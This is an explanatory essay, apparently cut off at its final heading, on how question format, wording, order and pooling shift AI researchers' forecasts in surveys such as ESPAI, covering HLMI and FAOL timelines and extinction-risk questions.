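# How question wording, anchors and feedback summaries shift expert forecasts of AI

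## How an expert forecast is elicited and where the designer's choices enter

Expert elicitation means collecting judgments from specialists, usually as probabilities or dates, about matters that nobody can yet measure. For artificial intelligence, this mostly means surveys in which AI researchers or experienced forecasters estimate when machines will match human workers, or how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction. The survey's designer writes the questions, chooses the form of the answers, decides whether respondents see one another's views, and combines hundreds or thousands of replies into one number. Any of these decisions can move that number. *Steering* means a shift that comes from the survey's design rather than from new evidence about the event, whether or not the designer intends or notices it.

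### From question to headline

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, is a well-documented example of an expert forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Its headline figure was a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047.

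In the survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to judge feasibility, not adoption, to ignore cases such as jury service where being human is a requirement, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Each part of this wording is a design choice that can affect the answers; without the last assumption, for instance, respondents could factor wars and bans into their dates. In the same survey, a version about occupations instead of tasks, called full automation of labor (FAOL), produced a 50% date of 2116.

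The next choice is the answer format. The survey asked a random half of the respondents how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years (a *fixed-years question*). It asked the other half in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (a *fixed-probabilities question*). Most other milestones in the survey used 50 years instead of 40. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and the team kept it so that the series stayed comparable.

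The effects of examples and question order are harder to separate. Respondents estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, before they estimated a date for the full automation of labor. No such questions preceded the HLMI question. Thinking about surgeons first could plausibly lead respondents to give a later date. Grace and colleagues list this among several possible reasons for the gap between 2047 and 2116, but do not settle on one.

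ESPAI has a single round, so nobody revised an answer after seeing what the group thought. Leaving out feedback is a design choice too.

Pooling the answers required several more decisions. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves of the 1,714 people in the HLMI sample, giving the two answer formats equal weight. They then read off the year in which the average curve crossed 50%. When a respondent wrote "never", the team entered 100,000,000 years.

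The last stage is the published summary, which other people then summarize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, gives the 2047 figure in the opening paragraph of its summary. It also repeats the FAOL date but describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question instructed respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

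### Framing effects and anchors

Why would such choices matter to people who know the subject? Part of the answer comes from two lines of work in psychology.

A *framing effect* occurs when people answer logically equivalent, or nearly equivalent, questions differently because the wording or structure differs. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three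 chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, even though saving 200 of 600 people leaves the same 400 dead. The researchers found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Those students were stating a preference, whereas forecasters state beliefs, so research on anchoring is closer to the case of AI surveys. An *anchor* is a number, example or scenario shown to respondents that pulls their answers toward it. In an earlier paper, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman had subjects watch a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. Subjects judged whether the percentage of United Nations member states that were African was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying for accuracy did not shrink the effect.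 These subjects had good reason to ignore a number they had seen come from a wheel, whereas a date printed in a survey question looks much more like a hint from someone who knows.

### One belief, two ways of asking

The two ESPAI answer formats are a possible framing effect only if they really are equivalent, and showing that they are takes a little mathematics. A *cumulative distribution* is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. Write F(t) for the probability that it happens within t years. F can rise or stay level but never fall, because anything that has happened by year 10 has also happened by year 20. Take an invented forecaster with these beliefs:

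| Years from now (t) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability it has happened, F(t) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% |

She answers a fixed-years question about 10, 20 and 40 years by reading the table downward, which gives 30%, 65% and 90%. She answers a fixed-probabilities question about 10%, 50% and 90% by reading it upward to find the t at which F(t) reaches each value, which gives 5, 15 and 40 years. The two sets of answers share only one point, but all of them lie on the same curve. If she is consistent, the format cannot change the curve she reports.

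However, three points do not determine a whole curve, so the gamma curves fitted to her two sets of answers may differ somewhat if her beliefs are not gamma-shaped. A small gap between formats could come from the fitting alone.

In practice, people are not consistent in this way. *Judgment under Uncertainty* reports a test of the same equivalence, using 24 quantities with known values, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, some subjects gave a figure that they judged to have a 10% chance, or a 90% chance, of being above the true value. Other subjects saw the medians of those figures and gave the odds that each one was above the true value. Consistent judgments would have reproduced the original odds of 9:1, but the median answer was 3:1.

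Because the true values were known, Tversky and Kahneman could also check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that the value-givers gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, so they were overconfident. The odds-givers were too cautious, as events they put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time. The proposed explanation is anchoring, in which people start from an initial number and adjust too little. Someone asked for a value starts from a best guess, while someone asked for a probability may start from even odds or from the value in the question.

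AI researchers show a similar inconsistency. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, reports that question format affected the answers to every forecasting question. In a 2019 survey analyzed in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), format was the only significant predictor of timeline length in a model that also included demographic traits.

### Why one version of a question is not enough

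Suppose a question's wording adds ten years to everybody's answer. The average rises by ten years and the spread stays the same, so the results look exactly like those of a panel that expects the event ten years later. Recruiting more respondents does not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted average.

The basic test for steering is therefore a *split sample*, which randomly assigns respondents to one of two wordings and compares the answers. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, in knowledge, temperament and exposure to the news, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. If μ is the panel's underlying average belief and s₁ and s₂ are the shifts that the two wordings cause, the group averages are μ + s₁ and μ + s₂, and their difference is s₁ − s₂. The test works on events decades away because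 μ cancels.

This also limits the test. It measures only the difference between the shifts that the two wordings cause, so it cannot show which wording produces answers closer to the truth, and it misses any shift that both share. If the two versions describe different events, the answers may reasonably differ.

Split-sample tests sometimes find that a change in wording makes little difference. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a definition of AI safety research with four examples, and gave others the same definition plus a fifth example, about reducing bias in AI models. Both groups then said how much society should prioritize such research. Across 1,329 people the difference was negligible (p = 0.564, or 0.03 standard deviations), and the team merged the answers. A sample of that size is unlikely to have missed a large effect, though it could have missed a small one.

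### The Delphi method

In a *Delphi study*, anonymous experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. The *coordinator*, the person or team in charge, writes the questions, collects the replies and sends back the summary, typically the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the middle half of the answers). Coordinators often also collect reasons from the experts with the most extreme answers, edit them and send them out with the summary. After a few rounds, a statistic of the final answers, such as the median, serves as the group's view.

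RAND developed the method during its work for the US military in the early Cold War. Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early use, in which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their final answers ranged from 167 to 360.

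Dalkey and Helmer, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described Delphi's aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus that a group of experts could provide. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) described three problems with face-to-face discussion. The person who talks most has too much influence, although he saw "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". Much of the talk serves individual or group interests rather than helping to solve the problem, and members feel pressure to conform. Anonymity was meant to reduce the influence of dominant talkers, and controlled feedback was meant to reduce irrelevant talk. A statistical group answer was meant to reduce the pressure to conform by giving the group a result without requiring its members to agree.

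The drawback is that the coordinator must decide which statistics to send back, whose reasons to include and in what words, and when to stop. A one-round survey requires none of these decisions. Dalkey tried adding reasons to the feedback and found no sign that they improved accuracy. Sackman concluded in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a RAND publication, that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

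### Agreement, stability and accuracy

The bomb estimates began a factor of 100 apart and finished a factor of about two apart. *Agreement* means that the answers lie close together. It is the easiest property of a panel to see, and Delphi studies reliably produce it. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) described pronounced convergence over the rounds in most cases.

*Stability* means the panel gives the same answer when the designer asks an equivalent question in different words. *Accuracy* is how well the answers match what happens, which for probabilities means calibration across many events.

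A panel can have agreement, stability or accuracy without the other two. In Dalkey's experiments, which RAND ran in 1968, students answered almanac questions, so he could score every answer. The correlation between the spread of a group's answers and the error of its median was only 0.26. Average error did rise with spread, so agreement was some evidence of accuracy. But once the students had seen the group's median, their answers converged by more than the gain in accuracy justified. A panel can also be stable and wrong if its members share a misconception that rewording the question doesn't change. And a panel whose answers are scattered can have an accurate average if individual errors cancel.

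Unstable forecasts are stronger evidence of inaccuracy than stable forecasts are of accuracy. If two equivalent questions produce different dates, at most one can be right. Grace and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own survey and count its framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

Direct evidence on accuracy is scarce, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts from which to judge calibration. Resolving a forecast can be awkward, as one ESPAI milestone shows. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that within 27 years AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The milestone requires a solution "without more input from humans", so on a strict reading a proof would not count if a mathematician guided an AI system through the early part and the system finished it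 alone. One early success would not refute the forecast either, because a 50% chance within 27 years leaves some probability for the first few, so judging calibration requires many resolved questions.

In the meantime, a panel can be judged by a weaker standard. A consensus is *informative* if it changes more with evidence about AI than with the design of the survey. Both effects can be measured, at least roughly. Repeating one question as the technology changes gives an estimate of the effect of evidence, though publicity or a different mix of respondents can also shift the answers. Splitting the panel between wordings on a single date gives an estimate of the effect of design. A panel that meets this standard can still be inaccurate, because people can overreact to news.

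The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 editions of ESPAI, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Within the 2023 edition, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date 69 years further away. It remains disputed how much of that gap comes from the wording and how much from a real difference between the two events.

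## Two rewordings that move AI researchers' timelines

The ESPAI team assigns question wordings at random, so its data can show how far a small change in wording moves the forecasts of one population. The two changes that move the dates most are asking for years instead of probabilities and asking about occupations instead of tasks.

### Who answers, and which wording they get

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* covers the 2016 edition of the survey, which received replies from 352 of 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the recent authors at the same conferences and got 738 replies. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people from six venues, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that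 people with strong views on risk would have no special reason to take part. Grace and colleagues found that widening the pool made little difference to the HLMI date, with authors from the two original conferences and the four new venues giving dates about three months apart.

A fourth edition of the survey went out in 2024. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that the results were "coming soon". They don't appear to have come out since, so the 2023 figures are the latest.

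The survey assigns questions to respondents at random. Most get the HLMI question and a minority get the FAOL question instead (1,714 and 774 usable answers in 2023). Respondents assigned fixed years or fixed probabilities keep that format throughout, to limit confusion. Before launch, test respondents think aloud as they take the survey so the team can learn how they understand each question. Early editions showed that answers depended on the wording, so the team kept all the wordings in later editions. This makes the editions comparable, but it also carries over any flaw in the original comparison.

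### Years against probabilities

In 2023, the 875 people asked the fixed-probabilities question gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040. The 837 people asked the fixed-years question gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, by 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging the two groups' curves.

Those dates depend on fitted curves, but the gap is already there in the raw answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answer to each of the six HLMI questions:

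| Years from 2023 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% | | 50% | | 90% |
| Fixed years | | 10% | 30% | 50% | |

The fixed-probabilities group's forecasts reach 10% at year 5, 50% at year 20 and 90% at year 50. The fixed-years group's forecasts are lower, at 10% for year 10, 30% for year 20 and 50% for year 40, the last year asked about. They reach 10% and 50%, the two levels that both groups' forecasts include, twice as late as the fixed-probabilities group's.

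The lines separate almost immediately, and the gap keeps widening. At year 20, where no interpolation is needed, the median is 50% in the fixed-probabilities group and 30% in the other. Straight lines between the fixed-probabilities points give about 23% at year 10 and 77% at year 40, so the gap grows from roughly 13 percentage points at year 10 to 20 at year 20 and 27 at year 40. These are group medians, so neither curve necessarily matches any one respondent's views. But respondents were assigned to the groups at random, with more than 800 in each, so chance differences between the groups cannot plausibly explain a gap this wide.

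The same thing happens with nearer and more concrete events, such as machines becoming able to do the job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or sooner.

The 17-year gap is larger than the 11-year gap between respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia and all other respondents, and larger than the 13 years by which the pooled HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. If a consensus should respond more to evidence than to survey design, the HLMI date for any one year does poorly. The change between years is more reliable, because the team used the same mix of formats each time. Grace and colleagues point out that even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the pooled 2022 figure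 of 37 years.

Answers still varied more among respondents than between formats. In the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of answers for the 50% date ranged from 7 to 50 years.

### Other surveys that used both formats

The 2016 team saw the effect in both its pilot studies and its survey, and Grace and colleagues report that asking about fixed years again produced systematically later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Overlapping teams ran all these surveys with nearly the same questions, so evidence from other questionnaires is more useful.

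One such questionnaire, the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked its main sample about an easier target, in which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 289 respondents again gave shorter timelines under fixed probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports the difference as 57%, but this looks like a mistake. The statistical model predicts the natural logarithm of the number of years, and its coefficient for the format is −0.570. Since e^−0.570 is about 0.57, fixed-probabilities timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The standard error of 0.195 gives a range of roughly 17% to 61% shorter, which includes the halving found in ESPAI.

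The paper also warns that none of its significant predictors would survive a correction for the number of variables tested, which guards against results that look significant only by chance. Chance is less of a concern for question format than for the other variables, because the 2016 survey had already suggested that format has an effect and in which direction.

A smaller result from the same survey suggests that format can also affect apparent changes of mind. The team resurveyed people from 2016 and matched 49 of them with their earlier forecasts, each in the same format as before. Their pooled date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. When the team split the answers by format, only the fixed-years answers had shifted significantly (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.86 for fixed-probabilities answers). With so few people, this could easily be noise.

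The effect did not clearly reappear in a survey on a different subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when there would be an AI system with experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, while others gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, the team found that the median forecasts did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.882).

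The researchers' raw answers fit that result less neatly. With fixed dates, their median probability was 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. With fixed probabilities, their median years were 2030, 2050 and 2100. A straight line between the first two gives about 18% for 2034, below the fixed-date 25%, but the figure for 2100 is 90%, above the fixed-date 70%. The two curves therefore cross, while the HLMI curves do not. The study differs from ESPAI in the event it asks about, its dates and its opening question about the present day, any of which could explain the difference. Respondents also could not choose "never" under fixed probabilities, which Dreksler and colleagues say may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable.

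### Why fixed years might give later dates

No one has established the cause, and *Forecasting AI Progress* lists it as a question for future research.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of their almanac experiment does not fit HLMI well. Anchoring on a best guess would put the 10% and 90% dates too close together and make the curve too steep. Anchoring on even odds would keep probabilities too close to 50% and make the curve too flat. A steep curve and a flat curve with roughly the same midpoint should cross, which is about what happened with subjective experience. The HLMI curves do not cross within the range the questions cover, and their midpoints differ by a factor of two.

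A better-fitting explanation may be that people start from the present, when machines cannot yet do everything, and adjust too little. When asked for a probability, they would start near 0% and stop too low, which implies a late date. They would suggest an early date if asked for one directly, because they would start from today and stop too soon. None of these surveys tested this explanation, but a split sample could do so by asking some respondents for the chance that HLMI will still *not* exist in 20 years. If people work upward from zero, their answers should imply unusually early dates.

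The years named in the question may also be anchors. A respondent asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may take these as sensible horizons and spread her probabilities across them. The 2019 survey accidentally tested this, though rather poorly. For its milestone questions, the team replaced the 10, 20 and 50 years used in 2016 with 1, 5 and 10. Forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones were earlier than in 2016, and the forecast for matching the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition was 29 years earlier. The paper treats this as growing optimism about AI. That may well be right, especially since the 2019 wording set a higher bar by requiring that a lab had achieved the milestone and made it public. Still, the shorter horizons, which were shown to half the sample, could have produced some of the shift.

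Asking when the chance of an event will reach 90% also assumes that it eventually will. ESPAI respondents could type "never", but very few seem to have done so. In Adamczewski's figures, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years. The team recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years, so about four "never" answers among 875 people would produce that mean. In the fixed-years group, at least 15% of people gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years. Doubters may find it easier to write a small percentage than to reject a question's premise.

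Finally, some people misread the fixed-years question. In 2023 the team discarded answers from 206 respondents whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. It also discarded answers that added up to 100% from 67 people who had made this mistake elsewhere in the survey. They had apparently divided 100% among the three periods. Someone who did this with rising numbers every time, such as 10%, 30% and 60%, would have passed the filter. The team would then have recorded a 60% chance of HLMI within 40 years when the respondent meant 100%. This error can only make the recorded dates too late. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could remove every set that adds up to 100% and see how much of the gap remains.

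### Which format is closer to the truth

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that earlier forecasting research gave "no clear guidance" on which format is more accurate, so the 2016 team averaged the two. Averaging is reasonable when nobody knows which format is better, but it is the best choice only if the two err by similar amounts in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they do. The almanac experiment is little help, since both formats produced poorly calibrated answers.

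More recently, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the formats on questions that resolve within months. For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, they recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the dollar's closing value against the ruble on a given day. In the probability format, participants divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the quantile format, they gave the five values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below. Fixed-years questions resemble the probability format and fixed-probabilities questions resemble the quantile format, though ESPAI's fixed-years questions ask for the cumulative probability by each year rather than a share for each range.

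Participants answered the same two sets of questions near the start and at the end of the study, with the formats swapped. Their accuracy scores were more consistent when they gave quantiles, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two occasions, against 0.26 when they gave probabilities. Scores from the surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in quantile accuracy at the start and end, and 17% of the variation in probability accuracy. Zhu and colleagues recommend quantiles to anyone trying to identify good forecasters, though some participants found quantiles confusing and gave values out of order.

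This is evidence that quantile scores are a more reliable measure of a forecaster's skill, but it doesn't show whether quantile forecasts are closer to the outcome. The study scored the two formats with different rules, so their errors are not directly comparable. Simulations by the same team also suggest that the scoring matters, because probability scores bunch together when events turn out as expected, which makes it harder to tell skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. Results from questions such as next month's exchange rate also may not carry over to forecasts about the automation of every human task.

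ESPAI's own milestones could give a more relevant answer. Each of the 39 tasks in the 2023 edition drew about 250 estimates, split between the two formats. The pooled forecasts gave all but six tasks at least even odds of being achieved within ten years. As labs reach or miss these milestones, researchers can score each format separately. An early count in *Forecasting AI Progress* pooled the formats and was inconclusive. The 2016 answers implied that about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and two were.

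Even a clear result could mislead, because a general advance in AI brings many milestones forward together. If AI improves faster than researchers expected in 2023, the question format that produces earlier dates will look more accurate on nearly every task, even if it is no better at measuring what people believe. A fair test would need to include periods, or other technologies, in which progress was slower than expected.

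### Tasks against occupations

The HLMI question is about machines that can "accomplish every task" better and more cheaply than people. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", and its definition refers to the work of any occupation as "the task". Yet the 50% dates have been far apart in every published edition:

| Edition | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
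| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues also give the 2016 survey's FAOL date as 2136 in one place, but the original paper reported 122 years from 2016, which is 2138.

The order of the dates is stranger than the size of the gap between them. If an occupation is a complicated task, or a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL cannot come after HLMI. The probability of FAOL should therefore be at least as high as the probability of HLMI at every date, but the panel gave FAOL lower probabilities.

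The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not create it. In the fixed-years groups, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. In the fixed-probabilities groups, the median 50% date was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The exact figure of 69 years is less reliable. The fixed-years FAOL question stops at 50 years, where the median answer was still only 10%, so for most people in that group the 50% date comes from a part of the fitted curve beyond any answer they gave. The pooled dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

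FAOL dates also vary more from one edition to the next, partly because fewer people answer that question. Between 2016 and 2022 the FAOL date moved 26 years later, while the HLMI date barely changed. Between 2022 and 2023 both dates moved earlier, so the direction of that change did not depend on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations. Both changes were statistically significant among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format.

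### Testing the explanations for the gap

Respondents may take "task" to mean something narrow with a clear end, such as translating a page, and "occupation" to include judgment, responsibility and dealing with other people. If so, they are predicting when two different events will happen, and their answers need not conflict.

The dates for single occupations give this some support. In 2016 the forecast for automating AI researchers alone ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied, while the forecast for every task was 45 years. In 2023 respondents again gave later dates for surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI. The gap therefore appears even when the question is about one occupation rather than all of them. Either people who answer the HLMI question do not count AI research as a task, in which case the HLMI date is a sound forecast of a less demanding milestone,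 or they do not think of it, in which case the date is too early by the panel's own judgment.

A narrower version of this explanation is that "occupation" makes respondents think of physical work and "task" does not, so they expect FAOL to come only after better robots. The answers about the last job to be automated are evidence against this. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Apart from some healthcare jobs, the main difficulty in these occupations is not manual. However, respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of their own field.

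Respondents may also have read "full automation of labor" as something that has happened in the economy, which is how Sarma and colleagues described it. But both definitions include the same instruction to judge feasibility, so this explanation works only if many respondents ignored that instruction in one question and followed it in the other.

Before respondents reach the full automation of labor (FAOL) question, they have already estimated when a job they expect to be among the last automated will become automatable. That estimate nearly determines their FAOL answer, because full automation arrives when the final occupation becomes automatable. Respondents who get the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) question aren't asked to look for the hardest task, so they may picture a typical one.

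If this is the cause, the earlier questions steer the forecast, but they may also improve it. The word "every" makes the date depend on the hardest job to automate, so respondents who have already looked for that job have done part of the thinking the question requires. The four occupations that respondents date first push the forecast in different directions. In 2016 people expected truck driving to be automatable within 10 to 13 years, which should make the FAOL date earlier. The sequence also doesn't easily explain why respondents give such a late date for the occupation of AI researcher, since that question comes before the one about the last job.

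Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for a disruption and given lower probabilities.

A rough calculation shows how much disruption respondents would have to expect for the instruction to explain the whole gap. Suppose the two questions describe the same event and a disruption would prevent it altogether. Then the chance of FAOL by a given year is the HLMI figure multiplied by 1 − d, where d is the chance of a disruption by that year. In the fixed-years groups, the mean answers for 10 years were 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL, so d would be about 67%. For 20 years they were 34.7% and 12.3%, so d would be about 65%. Respondents would have to believe that a disruption will probably halt science within a decade, and that the following decade adds no further risk. If a disruption only delayed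 automation, d would have to be even higher. The instruction may account for a few years of the gap, but it cannot plausibly explain most of it.

A third question in the survey doesn't settle whether the HLMI forecast of 24 years or the FAOL forecast of 93 is the better one. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they had worked in it. Projected forward at a constant pace, the median answer puts human level 19 years away, which is much closer to the HLMI forecast. However, this projection is for the typical area, while HLMI and FAOL both require even the slowest area to reach human level, so an early date for the typical area is compatible with either forecast.

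The evidence best supports an explanation that combines meaning and attention, in which "every task" and "all occupations" bring different examples to mind and the earlier questions widen the difference. ESPAI's data cannot show how much each contributes, because the three differences always occur together.

### An experiment that would separate them

The remedy is a *factorial design*, which varies each feature independently. The definition (tasks or occupations), the preliminary questions (present or absent) and the instruction about disruption (present or absent) each have two settings, which makes eight versions of the question. ESPAI uses two of them: tasks with the instruction and no preliminary questions, and occupations with the preliminary questions and no instruction. For the task versions, the preliminary questions would ask about four particular tasks and then about one likely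 to be among the last that machines master.

With random assignment to all eight versions, the effect of each feature is the average difference between answers to the four versions that have it and the four that don't. The 2023 edition collected 2,488 answers to the two questions. If spread evenly, each version would have 311 respondents and each side of every comparison would have 1,244, more than enough to detect effects of decades.

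If the gap between the two definitions remains when nobody sees preliminary questions, respondents are interpreting the definitions as different events. If the preliminary questions cause the gap, the HLMI date should move decades later once respondents have searched for the hardest task. The two effects could also interact, with preliminary questions mattering a lot for tasks, which people otherwise picture too narrowly, and hardly at all for occupations.

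The design still would not show whether any one person holds inconsistent beliefs, because each respondent sees only one version. A follow-up could then ask the same people for a date under the other definition and let them explain any difference between their two dates. Someone who says that running a hospital is not a task is reading the question differently. Respondents who instead see a conflict and change an answer had not thought it through, and it would be useful to know which date they change.

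The team could try this without breaking its series. It could keep the two existing versions for most respondents and give a random minority the FAOL definition with the instruction about disruption but without the preliminary questions. This third version would differ from the standard HLMI question only in its definition, so comparing the two would isolate the definition's effect.

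## Wording the extinction question for AI researchers

ESPAI asked four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. The median answers were all 5% or 10%, but the means ranged from 9% to 19%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Apart from its forecast dates, the survey is best known for that figure, although it did not ask for quite that probability.

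### The four questions

The oldest question dates from 2016, and nearly all respondents receive it. They are asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These range from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Grace (2022) explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the level of badness seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two questions directly about extinction. The 2023 edition added another.

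The three direct questions do not tell anyone to assume HLMI. Each asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and they differ in the cause or the period they name. One gives the cause as "future AI advances". Another gives it as human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The newest repeats the "AI advances" wording and adds "within the next 100 years". In 2023 a random half of respondents got the plain "AI advances" question, and a random quarter got each of the others. Grace and colleagues report these results:

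| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact of HLMI "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A new wording can change the mean without changing the median because the median depends only on the middle of the group. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 13.2%. If a new wording raises the last answer to 80%, the mean rises to 19.2% and the median remains 5%. ESPAI's answers are similarly skewed, with many small numbers and a long tail of large ones, so the means depend heavily on the minority who gave large ones.

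Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be the more probable of the two, yet it got higher answers. It also did in 2022, with a mean of 20.5% against 15.7%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggests that this could be noise, since different people answered each question, or the *representativeness heuristic*, in which people judge how probable an event is by how well it matches their mental picture of such events. Noise was a reasonable guess in 2022, when each question had only about 150 answers, but it is less plausible now. Going by the published standard deviations, the 2023 difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, and it is in the same direction as in 2022. Naming a cause probably raises the answers somewhat.

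The overall-impact question is harder to reconcile with the others. It gives extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. It also assumes HLMI, which should raise the risk if it has any effect, unless weaker AI is more dangerous. The mean for "extremely bad" should therefore be at least as high as the mean for the question about AI advances, but it is much lower. Perhaps respondents assign less probability to any one outcome when they have to fill in five, or perhaps some of them do not count disempowerment as "extremely bad".

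The mean for this question also fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the means for the two direct questions asked in both years hardly changed. If researchers had become less worried overall, all three means should have fallen. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions between the two editions, which may have contributed to the drop. The larger pool of respondents is another possible reason.

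### How round numbers distort the comparison

The median forecast doubles, from 5% to 10%, when the question asks about a loss of control rather than AI advances, but the underlying change in answers is much smaller. People asked for a probability like this tend to write 5% or 10% and seldom 7%, so the median can stay at 5% while many answers change, and then jump. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more was 47% for AI advances and 51% for loss of control, and that difference of about four percentage points was enough to move the median. The 100-year limit had a larger effect, lowering the share from 47% to 41%, but it left the median unchanged.

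Grace suspected something like this in 2022, when she pointed out that the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

Rounding can also hide or exaggerate an effect in one person's answers. Someone whose belief rises from 4% to 6% may write 5% both times, while someone whose belief rises from 7% to 8% may switch from 5% to 10%. Some respondents may also write 5% when they think the chance is far smaller, and detecting that takes a different kind of experiment.

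The share of respondents at or above a threshold has a similar weakness, because it depends heavily on how people who answered exactly 10% are counted. Grace and colleagues say in one place that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave *more* than a 10% chance. That cannot be right for loss of control, where the median was exactly 10%. At most half of the answers can have been higher, so the 51% must include people who answered 10%. Publishing the whole distribution for each wording, or at least the shares above several thresholds, would make the comparison less sensitive to round-number answers that fall exactly on a threshold.

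### Dietterich's objection

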